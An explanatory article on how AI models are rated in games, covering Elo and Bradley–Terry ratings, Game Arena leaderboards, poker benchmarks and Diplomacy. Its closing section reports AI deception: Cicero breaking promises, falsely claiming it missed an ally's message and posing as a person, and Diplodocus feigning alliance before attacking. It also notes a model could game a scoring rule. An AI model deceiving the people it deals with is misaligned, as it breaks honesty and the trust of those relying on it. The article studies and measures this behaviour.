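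Kaggle ran most of the round robin for the official ranking off camera. In a statement quoted in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025), it later reported 40 or more matches per pair, not the more than 100 that Google had announced. The 28 pairings therefore produced at least 1,120 games. The ranking also put o3 above Grok 4, with estimated human ratings of 1686 and 1395.

### From results to ratings

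The Elo system, named after the physicist and chess player Arpad Elo, gives each player a number. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score in a game between them is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 gives 76% and 400 gives 91%.

After a game, the system adjusts A's rating according to how far the actual score, S, differed from the expected one:

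new R_A = R_A + K(S − E_A).

The constant K controls how much a rating changes after each game. With K = 20, a player who beats someone rated 100 points higher gains 20 × (1 − 0.36), or about 13 points, where 0.36 is the player's expected score. The opponent loses the same number. Updating after each game suits people, because their skill changes over time. A language model with fixed weights does not change between games, so organizers can calculate ratings from all the results at once.

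The usual method for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952. It gives each player i a positive strength γ_i and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j).

A player with twice the opponent's strength should win two games in three. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded results most probable, which happens when each player's predicted total score matches the actual total. Setting R_i = 400 log₁₀ γ_i converts each strength γ_i into a rating, and these ratings satisfy the Elo formula above.

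By this formula, o3's 291-point lead over Grok 4 gives it an expected score of about 84%. Ignoring draws, it would win a four-game match 4–0 about half the time, since 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5. Its 4–0 win in the exhibition final fits the ranking, but the perfect score makes the gap look larger than it was.

The choice of openings can also make a large difference to the ratings. Under the formula, the invented score of 50.5% from balanced positions corresponds to a lead of about 3 rating points, while the invented score of 60% from unbalanced positions corresponds to a lead of about 70.

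Ratings from different pools of players are not directly comparable, because adding the same number to every rating in a pool leaves all the predicted results unchanged. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* uses chess engines as fixed reference points and puts Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model from late 2026, at about 2243 on the Lichess chess site's scale. The model had played only 13 games at that setting, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2038 to 2449. Language models have clearly improved since the exhibition, but the difference between o3's 1686 and this 2243 does not measure how much. TCEC requires a rating of about 3000 for entry, so specialized engines remain far ahead.

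### Why the best player often loses a knockout

A paper on Game Arena from November 2026 makes it possible to work out how reliably a knockout finds the best entrant. On its combined leaderboard for ten games, Gemini 4 Carbon has 424.1 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has 313.3. The difference is 110.8, so Carbon's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−110.8/400)) ≈ 0.65.

Suppose an entrant has this edge over every opponent in an eight-player knockout where each match is a single game and there are no draws. It has to win three games in a row, and the chance of that is 0.654³ ≈ 0.28. The best player therefore fails to win the event almost three times out of four. It is still the favorite, because if the other seven are equally strong, each has a chance of only about 10%.

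Longer matches help.

| Length of each match | Chance of winning a match | Chance of winning the knockout |
|---|---|---|
| One game | 65% | 28% |
| Best of five | 77% | 46% |
| Best of 25 | 94% | 84% |

The 28% figure is not an estimate for the August exhibition, because that event used four-game matches and a real favorite usually meets some opponents weaker than the second-best player. In games with cards or dice, luck makes results vary even more.

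### The Game Arena leaderboard

Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, rated 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI using results from 147,015 episodes. An episode is one complete contest, such as a chess game or a 100-hand poker match. Five of the ten games are board games in which both sides see everything: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action. In poker, Bargaining and Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves, players lack some information. In the last two, Word Association and Coin Game, teams of two compete, and one model plays both members of a team.

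Playing every pair equally often would have wasted money on lopsided matchups. The organizers instead set a target T for each pair, such as 20 chess games in each seat order. Their scheduling software repeatedly fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results so far and estimates its confidence, q, that it has the two models in the right order. Up to q = 0.95, the target stays at T. Above that, it shrinks to

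(1 − x³)T, with x = 20(q − 0.95).

At 98% confidence, for example, x is 0.6 and the software still requires 78 of the original 100 episodes, while at complete confidence it requires none. Close pairs therefore play nearly their full quota. The evaluation cost $1.44 million instead of $3.81 million, and poker accounted for 72.5% of the spending.

When a player's seat can affect the result, the models replay each episode with their seats swapped, as in Game Arena's poker contest. The first player can force a win in Four in a Row, and the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 recorded games of Dark Hex. Without the swap, a model could rank higher by moving first more often.

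To combine the games, the researchers reduced each episode to a win, draw or loss and weighted the results so that every game had the same total influence, with poker's 29,932 episodes counting as much as chess's 8,838. Reducing episodes to wins, draws and losses discards information in games where both sides can gain. In Bargaining, two players divide a set of items that they value differently, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The leaderboard counts one player's win as the other's loss, so a deal that leaves both better off gives the pair no more credit than a bad one.

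Each rating has a 95% confidence interval. To calculate the intervals, the researchers drew a new set of results at random from the records 500 times, allowing repeats and keeping the set the same size. They refitted the ratings each time and took the range that held the middle 95% of each model's ratings. Carbon's interval runs from 416 to 432 and Astra's from 306 to 321, so chance in the recorded games is unlikely to explain the gap. The intervals of the second- and third-place models, Gemini 4 Argon at 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 356, overlap. The data separate 691 of the 741 possible pairs of models, but only 11 of the 38 adjacent pairs in the ranking.

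An earlier chess round robin shows how hard it can be to settle first place. Each of its 18 models played 680 games, but the top two finished only 6.7 points apart, with an interval for the difference from −62 to +67. When Plomecka and colleagues replayed the tournament with their scheduler, it needed about 1,460 of the 6,120 games to put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full event, though it usually ranked the runner-up first.

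The leaderboard's intervals account for luck in the games but not for the effect of the harness, the software around each model. After a harness update, the researchers retested eight models, and all eight gained between 21 and 101 points. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 46 to 147. Over the same period, the ratings of fifteen models with unchanged entries moved by between −27 and +19 points as new opponents joined the pool. A typical interval is 14 points wide, so the harness changed some models' ratings by several times that width.

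The paper also compares strength with cost. Carbon costs about 28 cents a turn, adjusted for differences between games, while second-placed Argon costs 7 cents. GPT-6 Luna, last with 78 points, costs 0.13 cents. A ranking by points alone does not separate better play from higher spending per turn.

### When one number is not enough

All these ratings depend on the assumption that a player's strength is a single quantity. Under this assumption, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C, by a margin that follows from the other two margins. Plomecka and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations, and their results for separate games show that it is only a rough approximation.

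| Game | Carbon's lead over Astra, in rating points | Carbon's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| All ten combined | +111 | 65% |
| Four in a Row | +302 | 85% |
| Chess | +211 | 77% |
| Bargaining | +71 | 60% |
| Checkers | +47 | 57% |
| Dots and Boxes | −716 | 2% |

Carbon ranked first overall but came last of all 39 models in Dots and Boxes, where players draw lines between dots and try to close squares. In that game, it also generated more text per turn than any other model. Carbon had not played poker, the game in which Astra ranked first, so the two models' combined ratings cover different sets of games. The 65% figure is an average over different kinds of games and does not predict results in any one of them well.

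Two models with nearly equal totals can also have opposite strengths. In the leaderboard's first release, Claude Opus 5 had 247 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243. Opus won 54 of their 68 games of checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, and drew one. Sol won all eight of their chess games and 118 of their 200 poker episodes. In Bargaining, Sol won eight episodes, Opus won two, and twelve were draws. Their combined ratings don't show which of them negotiates better.

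Even within one game, a single rating per player cannot represent results that form a cycle. Suppose three programs play rock-paper-scissors, one always choosing rock, one paper, and one scissors. In a round robin, each wins once and loses once, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same rating. It then predicts a 50% chance of winning for each side in every match, even though the winner is certain.

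Now someone enters a second copy of Rock, which draws with the first. Paper beats both copies, while Scissors loses to both.

| Program | Score with three entrants | Rating | Score with a second Rock | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1 of 2 | 0 | 2 of 3 | +92 |
| Rock (each copy) | 1 of 2 | 0 | 1.5 of 3 | 0 |
| Scissors | 1 of 2 | 0 | 1 of 3 | −92 |

Paper now leads Scissors by 184 points, although neither program has changed. Under the model, Paper has a 74% chance of beating Scissors, but it loses to Scissors every time. Anyone able to submit several copies of an entrant could use this effect to raise the rating of whichever program beats that entrant.

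*Equilibrium ratings* deal with the copies by changing how much each opponent counts. They are based on a game in which two people each secretly nominate one of the programs, and the person whose program beats the other's wins. Someone who always nominated Rock would lose to an opponent who noticed and chose Paper. The only safe plan is to nominate Rock, Paper and Scissors at random, each a third of the time. Game theorists call a pair of such plans a Nash equilibrium, because neither person can do better by changing plans alone. A program's rating is its average result against this random mixture, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so all three programs score 0.

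With a second Rock in the field, a person following the safe plan still nominates a Rock a third of the time, split between the two copies. If they nominated Rocks more often, the other person would gain by choosing Paper. Against the safe plan, Paper still beats a Rock a third of the time and loses to Scissors a third of the time, so its rating stays at 0, as do the others. A newcomer that loses to everyone would get a rating of −1 and would never be nominated under the safe plan, so the others could not improve their ratings by beating it.

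David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed this method in 2018 as Nash averaging. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that it generalizes an older method known as maximal lotteries. The paper also notes that immunity to copies lets organizers accept every available test without removing redundant ones. This immunity holds for two-player zero-sum games, but some later extensions to more players or other payoffs lost it.

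*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) develops a three-player version to compare models on written questions. One player picks a question, and the other two each pick a model to answer it. A model's rating is how much the first of these two players' payoff would change if that player switched from the equilibrium plan to that model. No switch can improve on the equilibrium, so the best possible rating is 0. In a simulation, models built to maximize Elo ratings came to specialize in whatever skill the questions tested most often, while those built to maximize equilibrium ratings improved across several skills.

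The researchers also tried the method on 17 real models and 500 questions, with a Gemini model as the judge. When they added duplicates of questions on which a chosen model did badly, its Elo rating fell but the equilibrium ratings stayed the same. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives no guarantee for near-duplicates, though it reports that the rankings changed only gradually.

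Equilibrium ratings also have drawbacks. They remove the effect of copies from the rock-paper-scissors example, but Rock, Paper and Scissors are all rated 0, and only the full table of results shows that Paper beats Rock. If one entrant beats all the others, the safe plan is to nominate it every time, so everyone else's rating depends entirely on their games against that champion.

Game Arena uses both approaches. Its Werewolf leaderboard lists an equilibrium rating, as Kelly reports, while the combined leaderboard uses Bradley–Terry and gives each game equal weight. Half of the ten games are board games with no hidden information, so a model that is good at those has an advantage, much as Paper does when a second Rock is added to rock-paper-scissors. Plomecka and colleagues checked how much this matters by weighting categories of games equally instead. The top three stayed the same, but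 GPT-5.5 moved ahead of GPT-6 Astra into fourth place.

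## Poker contests, bluffing and luck

Poker, unlike chess, allows bluffing because each player holds cards that the others cannot see. Luck also matters far more in poker, so a contest must be much longer before its result provides evidence of skill.

Most AI poker contests use Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and then five shared cards are dealt face up, first three together, then a fourth, then a fifth. The players bet before the first shared cards and after each new stage. A player can check (pass without betting), bet, call (match a bet), raise (increase a bet), or fold (give up the hand and any chips already in the pot). If two or more players remain after the last round of betting, the best five-card hand wins. In *limit* games the rules fix the size of each bet, while in *no-limit* games a player can bet all their chips. *Heads-up* means only two people or programs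 play.

Before each hand, two players make forced bets called the small blind and the big blind. The big blind is usually twice the small blind, and results are normally compared in big blinds won per 100 hands. In a heads-up (two-player) game, a player who folds every hand loses half a big blind when posting the small blind and a full one when posting the big blind, which averages 75 big blinds per 100 hands.

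### Why a sound strategy bluffs

Suppose only the last betting round remains and the pot holds P chips. The first player has a hand that is certain either to win or to lose, and the second player does not know which. The first player can bet B chips or check. After a bet, the second player can call or fold.

Let x be the share of bluffs among the first player's bets. A call wins the pot and the bet, P + B, from a bluff, and loses B to a strong hand. On average it therefore gains

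x(P + B) − (1 − x)B.

Folding gains nothing. If the first player bluffs too rarely, a call loses money on average, so the second player can fold every time and the strong hands win nothing extra. If the first player bluffs too often, the second player can profit by always calling. The balance lies where calling and folding are worth the same:

x(P + B) = (1 − x)B, so x = B/(P + 2B).

A third of bets should be bluffs when the bet is the size of the pot, a quarter when it is half the pot, and two fifths when it is twice the pot. Larger bets can include more bluffs because the opponent has to risk more to win the same pot.

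In this example of what balance is worth, the pot and the bet are both 100 chips, and the first player is equally likely to have a strong or a worthless hand. To make bluffs a third of all bets, the first player bets every strong hand and half of the worthless ones. The table gives the first player's average gain in chips per hand.

| First player's plan with worthless hands | Second player always folds | Second player always calls | Second player calls half the time |
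|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| Bluff half the time | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Always bluff | 100 | 50 | 75 |

The balanced plan earns 75 whatever the second player does. Each of the other two plans earns only 50 against an opponent who has worked out which plan the first player is using. The last column shows the second player's balanced plan, which is to call with probability P/(P + B). Against that plan, a bluff wins 100 chips as often as it loses 100, so how often the first player bluffs makes no difference.

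A program can carry out the balanced plan with a table of probabilities and a random number generator. It does not need to represent what the opponent believes, or even that the opponent has beliefs. A programmer does not have to put the bluffs in by hand, either. One standard algorithm, counterfactual regret minimization, makes a program play itself repeatedly and shifts its play toward the actions that would have earned more. The resulting strategy includes bluffs because they increase winnings. A person who bluffs usually thinks about the opponent's beliefs, and a language model may too, but a bluff alone is not evidence of such thinking.

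### The Annual Computer Poker Competition

Researchers and hobbyists entered programs of this kind in the Annual Computer Poker Competition from 2006 to 2018. The organizers reduced the effect of luck with *duplicate* matches, in which they replayed each series of deals with the seats swapped and the programs' memories cleared. A program that won only because it held better cards should lose about as much in the replay. Game Arena now also replays deals with the seats swapped.

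A 2007 match against people shows how much it helps to have both sides play the same cards. Two professionals, Ali Eslami and Phil Laak, played limit hold'em against Polaris, a program from the University of Alberta. Laak received the cards that Polaris held against Eslami, and Polaris received Eslami's cards against Laak. According to the University of Alberta, Eslami lost $2,275 over four sessions and Laak won $2,670. Either result alone would have suggested a large difference in skill, but the two men's combined winnings were only $395.

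The scoring rule also affected who won, for example in the normal-pace event at the first competition in 2006. The University of Alberta published the results of every pairing. A positive number means that the program in that row won.

| | Alberta | Bluffbot | Monash | Teddy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alberta** | | +50 | +720 | +410 | +390 |
| **Bluffbot** | −50 | | +530 | −190 | +100 |
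| **Monash** | −720 | −530 | | +1170 | −30 |
| **Teddy** | −410 | +190 | −1170 | | −460 |

Bluffbot beat Monash, Monash beat Teddy, and Teddy beat Bluffbot, as in rock-paper-scissors. Monash nearly broke even overall, but only because it won so much from Teddy. Without Teddy, its average would have been −625.

Later competitions therefore named winners under two rules. *Total bankroll* added up each program's winnings against all the others, which favored programs that took a lot from weak opponents. *Instant runoff* removed the biggest loser, recalculated the totals without it and repeated the process until one program remained. This favored programs that were hard to beat, since weak opponents dropped out first.

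The instant-runoff and total-bankroll rules produced different winners in heads-up no-limit poker in 2012. IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, written by a member of the Alberta team, reports that Alberta's Hyperborean never lost a match and won the instant runoff. But Hyperborean was not designed to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, and it came second on total bankroll to Little.Rock, which had won many chips from weaker entries.

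Trying to exploit opponents could also backfire. In the total-bankroll event of heads-up limit poker, Alberta entered a program that devised new strategies during play, and it came fourth. The writer suspected that many opponents were already close to a Nash equilibrium, which left little to exploit. Slumbot, by the hobbyist Eric Jackson, won heads-up limit under both rules. Jackson had spent four months computing a near-equilibrium strategy on cheap machines, using counterfactual regret minimization.

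In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even in the long run (Fortune, 2019). With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee this, and two players can collude against a third.

By the time the competition ended, poker programs had overtaken professionals. In 2015 four professionals beat Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, by more than $700,000 over about 80,000 hands of heads-up no-limit, according to Card Player. DeepStack, from Alberta, then beat a group of professionals at the same game in a study of 44,000 hands that ended in December 2016. It won 49 big blinds per 100 hands, according to Amii's *DeepStack*. Carnegie Mellon's Libratus beat four leading specialists over 20 days in January 2017, and in 2019 its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables.

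### PokerBattle.ai and the size of luck

In October 2025 an online event called PokerBattle.ai put nine language models at the same no-limit tables for five days. None was a specialized poker program. Van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* describes four nine-player tables running in parallel, with blinds of $10 and $20. Each model had $100,000 in play money and bought in for $2,000, or 100 big blinds. The organizers recorded the models' reasoning along with their moves.

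OpenAI's o3 won $36,691, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 won $33,641 and xAI's Grok won $28,796. Meta's Llama 4 lost its entire $100,000, slightly more than those three won combined. According to FeedBagel's *AI Poker Tournament Results*, each of the top three played 3,799 hands.

TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* attributes o3's victory to the most consistent play. Whether o3 was better than Claude at all depends on how much luck contributed. Suppose a model's result over 100 hands has a standard deviation of 100 big blinds, a plausible figure for no-limit hold'em but an assumption here. The standard error, the typical size of the error that luck leaves in an average, shrinks with the square root of the number of hands. For 3,799 hands it is

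100/√37.99 ≈ 16 big blinds per 100 hands.

o3 won about 48 big blinds per 100 hands and Claude about 44, a gap of 4. If the two results are independent, which is only roughly true at shared tables, the standard error of the gap is √2 × 16, or about 23. A gap of 4 is well within what luck would produce between two equally good players. If o3 really were better by 4 big blinds per 100 hands, each model would need to play nearly half a million hands before a gap of that size stood out clearly from luck.

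The assumed standard deviation may even be too low, because some pots grew very large. Van der Hoeven describes a hand in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro put in 500 big blinds ($10,000) with a pair of queens against o3's pair of aces. That amount is more than three times the gap between first and second place.

The result does show that o3 was better than the average of its opponents, since its 48 big blinds are about three standard errors above zero. But that average included Llama 4, which played more than 60% of its hands and seldom folded. Other models adjusted by trying to play pots against only Llama 4. The final order partly reflects how much each model won from the weakest player, as total bankroll did in the older competition.

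### Kaggle's tournament and benchmark

Kaggle's heads-up poker contest of February 2026 was much larger. Its round robin had 900,000 hands, and each of the ten models played 180,000 of them. Under the same assumption about luck, the standard error for one model's win rate is about 2.4 big blinds per 100 hands, compared with 16 at PokerBattle.ai, and duplicated deals reduce it further. The top eight models also played a three-day knockout, which Kaggle streamed with commentary. Kelly announced that the full leaderboard would come out on the day of the final. As in chess, the leaderboard is better evidence of strength than the knockout.

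The benchmark continued after the event, and by October it covered 28 models and 29,932 episodes of 100 hands each, nearly three million hands in all. Plomecka and colleagues report a cost of $35.51 per episode, so the total was a little over $1 million. OpenAI models held the first three places.

| Model | Poker rating | 95% confidence interval | Cost per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 439 | 418 to 458 | 21.7 cents |
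| GPT-5.6 Sol | 417 | 403 to 433 | 11.2 cents |
| GPT-5.5 | 412 | 396 to 431 | 15.0 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 379 | 367 to 392 | 26.2 cents |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 377 | 362 to 391 | 1.4 cents |

The intervals of the top three overlap, so their order is uncertain. Gemini 3.7 Flash came fifth and cost about a fifteenth as much per turn as Astra.

Rating gaps also mean something different in poker than in chess, because the leaderboard counts each 100-hand episode as a win, draw or loss, and luck decides many of them. If the standard deviation is 100 big blinds per 100 hands, a player who wins an average of 5 big blinds per 100 hands finishes ahead in only about 52% of episodes, which corresponds to a lead of 14 rating points. Duplicated deals raise the percentage somewhat, but a small lead on the poker leaderboard can still represent a large difference in skill.

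This scoring also departs from the instruction to maximize expected winnings, because a player who finishes an episode one chip ahead gets the same credit as one who wins everything. A model that played only to maximize its rating would protect a lead near the end of an episode, even when a risky bet would win more chips on average.

### Taking luck out of the score

Matches between models can rank them but do not show how well any of them plays by an outside standard. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) used such a standard by matching language models against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to a Nash equilibrium. Its maker, GTO Wizard, sells poker training tools. In 2022 the program beat Slumbot, the last champion of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. Strong professionals typically win about 5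 big blinds per 100 hands against their usual opponents.

Each language model played 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit poker. The prompt included the opponent's name and instructions to maximize expected winnings and give a sentence or two of reasoning with each move. The models had no calculators or other tools.

With so few hands, the raw results would be nearly useless, so Provost and colleagues adjusted them with AIVAT, a method that subtracts luck where it can be calculated. Suppose a player has an 80% chance of winning a pot of 200 chips before the last card is dealt. The player's fair share is 160 chips, so winning the pot is 40 chips of good luck and losing it is 160 chips of bad luck. AIVAT credits the player with 160 either way. The correction doesn't favor anyone in the long run, because 80% of 40 equals 20% of 160.

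AIVAT applies this idea to several kinds of luck. It compares the model's prospects before and after each deal and removes the difference. Because the organizers know GTO Wizard AI's strategy, they can do the same for its random choices. They can also replace the hand it held with an average over all the hands it might have held, given its bets. They can't correct for the language model's random choices because they don't know its strategy.

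The method cuts the standard deviation to about a third. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, a contest needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

The adjustment changed the results for three of the strongest models. All figures are in big blinds per 100 hands, and both GPT models used their "extra high" reasoning setting.

| | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
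|---|---|---|---|
| Actual winnings | −26.3 | +29.1 | +20.9 |
| Winnings averaged over the opponent's possible hands | −26.0 | +5.5 | +5.6 |
| Luck in the cards | −11.4 | +9.6 | +7.2 |
| Luck in the opponent's choices | +1.4 | +13.8 | +18.8 |
| **Result without this luck** | **−16.0** | **−17.8** | **−20.4** |

The last row is the second row minus the two kinds of luck below it. In actual chips, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat GTO Wizard AI, while GPT-5.3 lost to it. After the adjustment, all three lost, and GPT-5.3 had the smallest loss of any model in the study. Its lead over the other two is too small to be reliable, because the standard errors after the adjustment are between 3 and 4.4, but all three losses are too large for luck to explain.

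Weaker models lost far more. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 31 big blinds per 100 hands and Grok 4 lost 60. An agent that only checked or folded lost 65. Folding every hand would have lost 75, but this agent lost slightly less because its opponent sometimes folded first or let it stay in for free. GPT-4, released in 2023, lost 136, about twice as much as the agent that only checked or folded.

Later models narrowed the gap. Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Texas Hold'em on GTOWizard HUNL* (2026) lists results from May 2026 that convert to a loss of 13.2 for GPT-5.5. With an aid called PokerSkill, GPT-5.5 lost only 5.7. PokerSkill's rules alone, without a language model, also lost 13.2, so the combination did better than either part. GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* stated in mid-2026 that no major language model had beaten its program. Those results predate GPT-6 Astra, which leads Kaggle's poker ranking.

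Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. About 2% of the time, GPT-5.3 was wrong about whether its two cards were the same suit, which affects how likely it is to make a flush. GPT-4 once read a board with three fives as having five.

The benchmark also misses an important kind of mistake. Provost and colleagues distinguish moves that lose money even against a perfect opponent from sound moves made too often or too rarely. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so only the first kind loses money against it. In the bluffing example above, a player who never bluffs and one who always bluffs both earn 75 chips against an opponent who calls half the time. A model could therefore bluff at the wrong rate and still do well on the benchmark, but lose heavily to an opponent who noticed.

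A measure of this weakness is *exploitability*, the most that an opponent who knew a player's strategy could win from that player. Full no-limit hold'em is too large for an exact calculation, but a public poker ladder run by Softmax measures exploitability exactly in two smaller games. One is Kuhn poker, which has only three cards and one betting round.

### Deliberate and accidental bluffs

Language models' written reasoning shows that many of their apparent bluffs were accidents. Victoria Livschitz, a poker player and former head of an AI lab, analyzed the hands and reasoning from PokerBattle.ai and, as van der Hoeven reports, found few deliberate bluffs. More often, a model bet because it had misread its hand or overestimated its chances. Such a bet looks like a bluff in the record of cards and moves, but the model believed that its hand was good. A researcher who counted bluffs without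 reading the reasoning would therefore overestimate how often the models tried to deceive.

The models also predicted more bluffing from their opponents than they did themselves. They often called on the assumption that an opponent was bluffing, at tables where hardly any model planned a bluff.

GPT-5.3 had a similar weakness against GTO Wizard AI. When the opponent raised before the shared cards appeared, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its very best hands and called with almost all the others it played, so a reraise revealed that it had a strong hand. An agent skilled at misleading opponents would also have reraised with some weaker hands.

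A model can describe a bluff as an attempt to create a false impression. In one hand that Provost and colleagues quote, Claude Opus 4.5 considered betting to represent a king it did not have. It checked instead because it had little chance of winning if the opponent called. It had also misread the board, seeing two kings where there was one. The passage shows a model reasoning about what a bet would suggest to an opponent, which a program that follows a table of probabilities never has to do. But this is a single example of a bluff that the model considered and did not make, and Provost and colleagues chose it to illustrate misread cards.

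Even frequent deliberate bluffs would be weak evidence of a model's disposition to deceive, since Kaggle and GTO Wizard told the models to maximize their winnings and a player who never bluffs wins less. The logs could, however, show how well a model bluffs. A good bluffer has to vary its play unpredictably, and language models may be poor at this. A game theorist commenting on SweetSoftPillow's *Poker Tournament for LLMs*, a forum thread about PokerBattle.ai, noted that a model asked for a random number from 1 to 10 will probably answer 3 or 7. Provost and colleagues likewise found that the models varied their moves much less than GTO Wizard AI did.

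Researchers could test whether a model's bluffing is balanced by collecting its bets in the last round, where a weak hand can no longer improve, and sorting them by size. According to the formula for balanced bluffing, bluffs should make up about a quarter of half-pot bets, a third of pot-sized bets and two fifths of bets twice the size of the pot. These shares are only a guide, because real hands are rarely certain to win or lose, and researchers would have to exclude bets that came from misread cards. The test would need far less data than a comparison of winnings. With 400 pot-sized bets, the standard error of the share is about 2.4 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a model that bluffs a third of the time from one that bluffs a quarter of the time.

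## Diplomacy contests and broken promises

In Diplomacy, players tell one another what they intend to do before each move, and the game software then records what they do. Researchers can therefore compare promises with actions turn by turn, although finding out why an agent broke a promise is harder. Poker players can bluff, but a bet asserts nothing, so poker logs contain no promises to check.

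### Rules that make a promise checkable

The board is a map of Europe in 1901 with 34 supply centers, which are provinces that let their owner maintain armies and fleets. The seven powers are Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Each starts with three centers and three units, except Russia, which has four of each. The first power to hold 18 centers wins.

After each round of private negotiation, players give their units secret orders. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring province or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across the sea. Each unit has a strength of 1, and each support adds 1. An attack succeeds only if it is stronger than the defense, so a player often needs a rival's help to take a defended province.

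Because orders are secret and simultaneous, a player who breaks a promise cannot have been reacting to what the other player ordered that turn. The game has no dice or cards, so luck cannot explain a broken promise either. Players write orders in a fixed notation, such as "A Par-Pic" for an army moving from Paris to Picardy, so software can check them.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, express the comparison as a formula. Suppose a player commits to an action a, either by offering it or by agreeing to someone else's proposal, and later submits a set of orders A. Then

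broken commitment = 1 if a is not in A, and 0 if it is.

### One promise and its possible explanations

In an example adapted from that paper, England has a fleet in Norway and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, the strait between Norway and Denmark. England offers to support the German fleet into Sweden, and Germany agrees. If a Russian fleet defends Sweden, Germany would attack with a strength of 2 against 1 and take the province.

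Instead, Germany orders its fleet into Norway, supported by a second German fleet in the North Sea. The attack captures Norway with a strength of 2 against England's 1, while England's fleet is supporting a move to Sweden that never happens. The formula gives 1 because the move to Sweden is not among Germany's orders.

It would also give 1 in several less sinister cases. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a record of Germany's plans and reasoning.

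| Germany's private record | Germany's order | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The plan already included an attack on Norway when Germany agreed to go to Sweden | Fleet to Norway | Planned lie |
| The plan was Sweden until France threatened Denmark | Fleet to Denmark | Changed mind |
| The reasoning places the German fleet in Sweden already | Fleet holds | Misread map |
| The reasoning says to move to Sweden, but the order calls the fleet an army | Software rejects the order, and the fleet holds | Illegal order |

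If Germany decides not to go to Sweden but keeps assuring England that it will, Germany is lying. Wongkamjan and colleagues also count it as deception when Germany changes its mind and doesn't tell England, because England then acts on outdated information.

The researchers asked human players to enter their planned orders before each round of negotiation, which provided the necessary records and also made it possible to measure persuasion. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if it appeared in the recipient's final orders but not in the recipient's original plan.

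### Bots without conversation

The first Diplomacy bots could not hold a conversation. From 2002, programs such as Albert and DipBlue could propose alliances and moves using fixed expressions in a formal language called DAIDE. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an academic contest, held Diplomacy events in 2017 and 2018. No entrant negotiated well enough to clearly outperform a baseline program that did not negotiate.

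Other researchers used Gunboat, a variant of Diplomacy without messages. An agent can still mislead an ally in it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of accounts of surprising AI behavior, includes one from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Meta's Diplomacy agents. Zijlstra played Austria in a game where Meta's program Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home center, then repeatedly ordered its units to support Austrian ones for no tactical benefit. Zijlstra took this as an offer of alliance and left Austria exposed, after which Diplodocus attacked. It had sent no messages, so it had neither lied nor broken a promise, and its moves don't show whether its calculations included winning Zijlstra's trust.

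### Cicero and honesty

Meta's Cicero (2022) played the full game of Diplomacy against people, exchanging messages with them in ordinary English. A planning component chose its moves, and a language model wrote messages to match them. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

Its makers said they had trained it to be "largely honest and helpful". Zijlstra gives a strategic reason for this, arguing that a good player lies sparingly because each lie makes the other player less likely to believe the next message.

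*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behavior by AI systems, disputes the makers' description of Cicero. It argues that an honest player must make commitments sincerely and then keep them, and it cites games in which Cicero failed to do each. Matching messages to the current plan cannot guarantee that an agent keeps its promises, because the planner may find a better move on a later turn. It also does not prevent false statements on other subjects, such as a message in which Cicero presented itself as a person with a girlfriend.

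Zijlstra also reports that when Cicero planned to attack a player, it drafted messages that were honest about the plan. A filter rejected them because sending them would have hurt its position, so Cicero sent nothing, which hid the plan without lying about it. After a move that an ally would dislike, Cicero often opened the next turn by apologizing that it had not seen the ally's message in time. This was a lie, because Cicero had received the message. Zijlstra suspects that it picked up the excuse from human games, where players often use it after a silence. The excuse worked well unless Cicero repeated it to the same player.

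Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how often Cicero broke its promises. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats, and used software to extract promised moves from the messages.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
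| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

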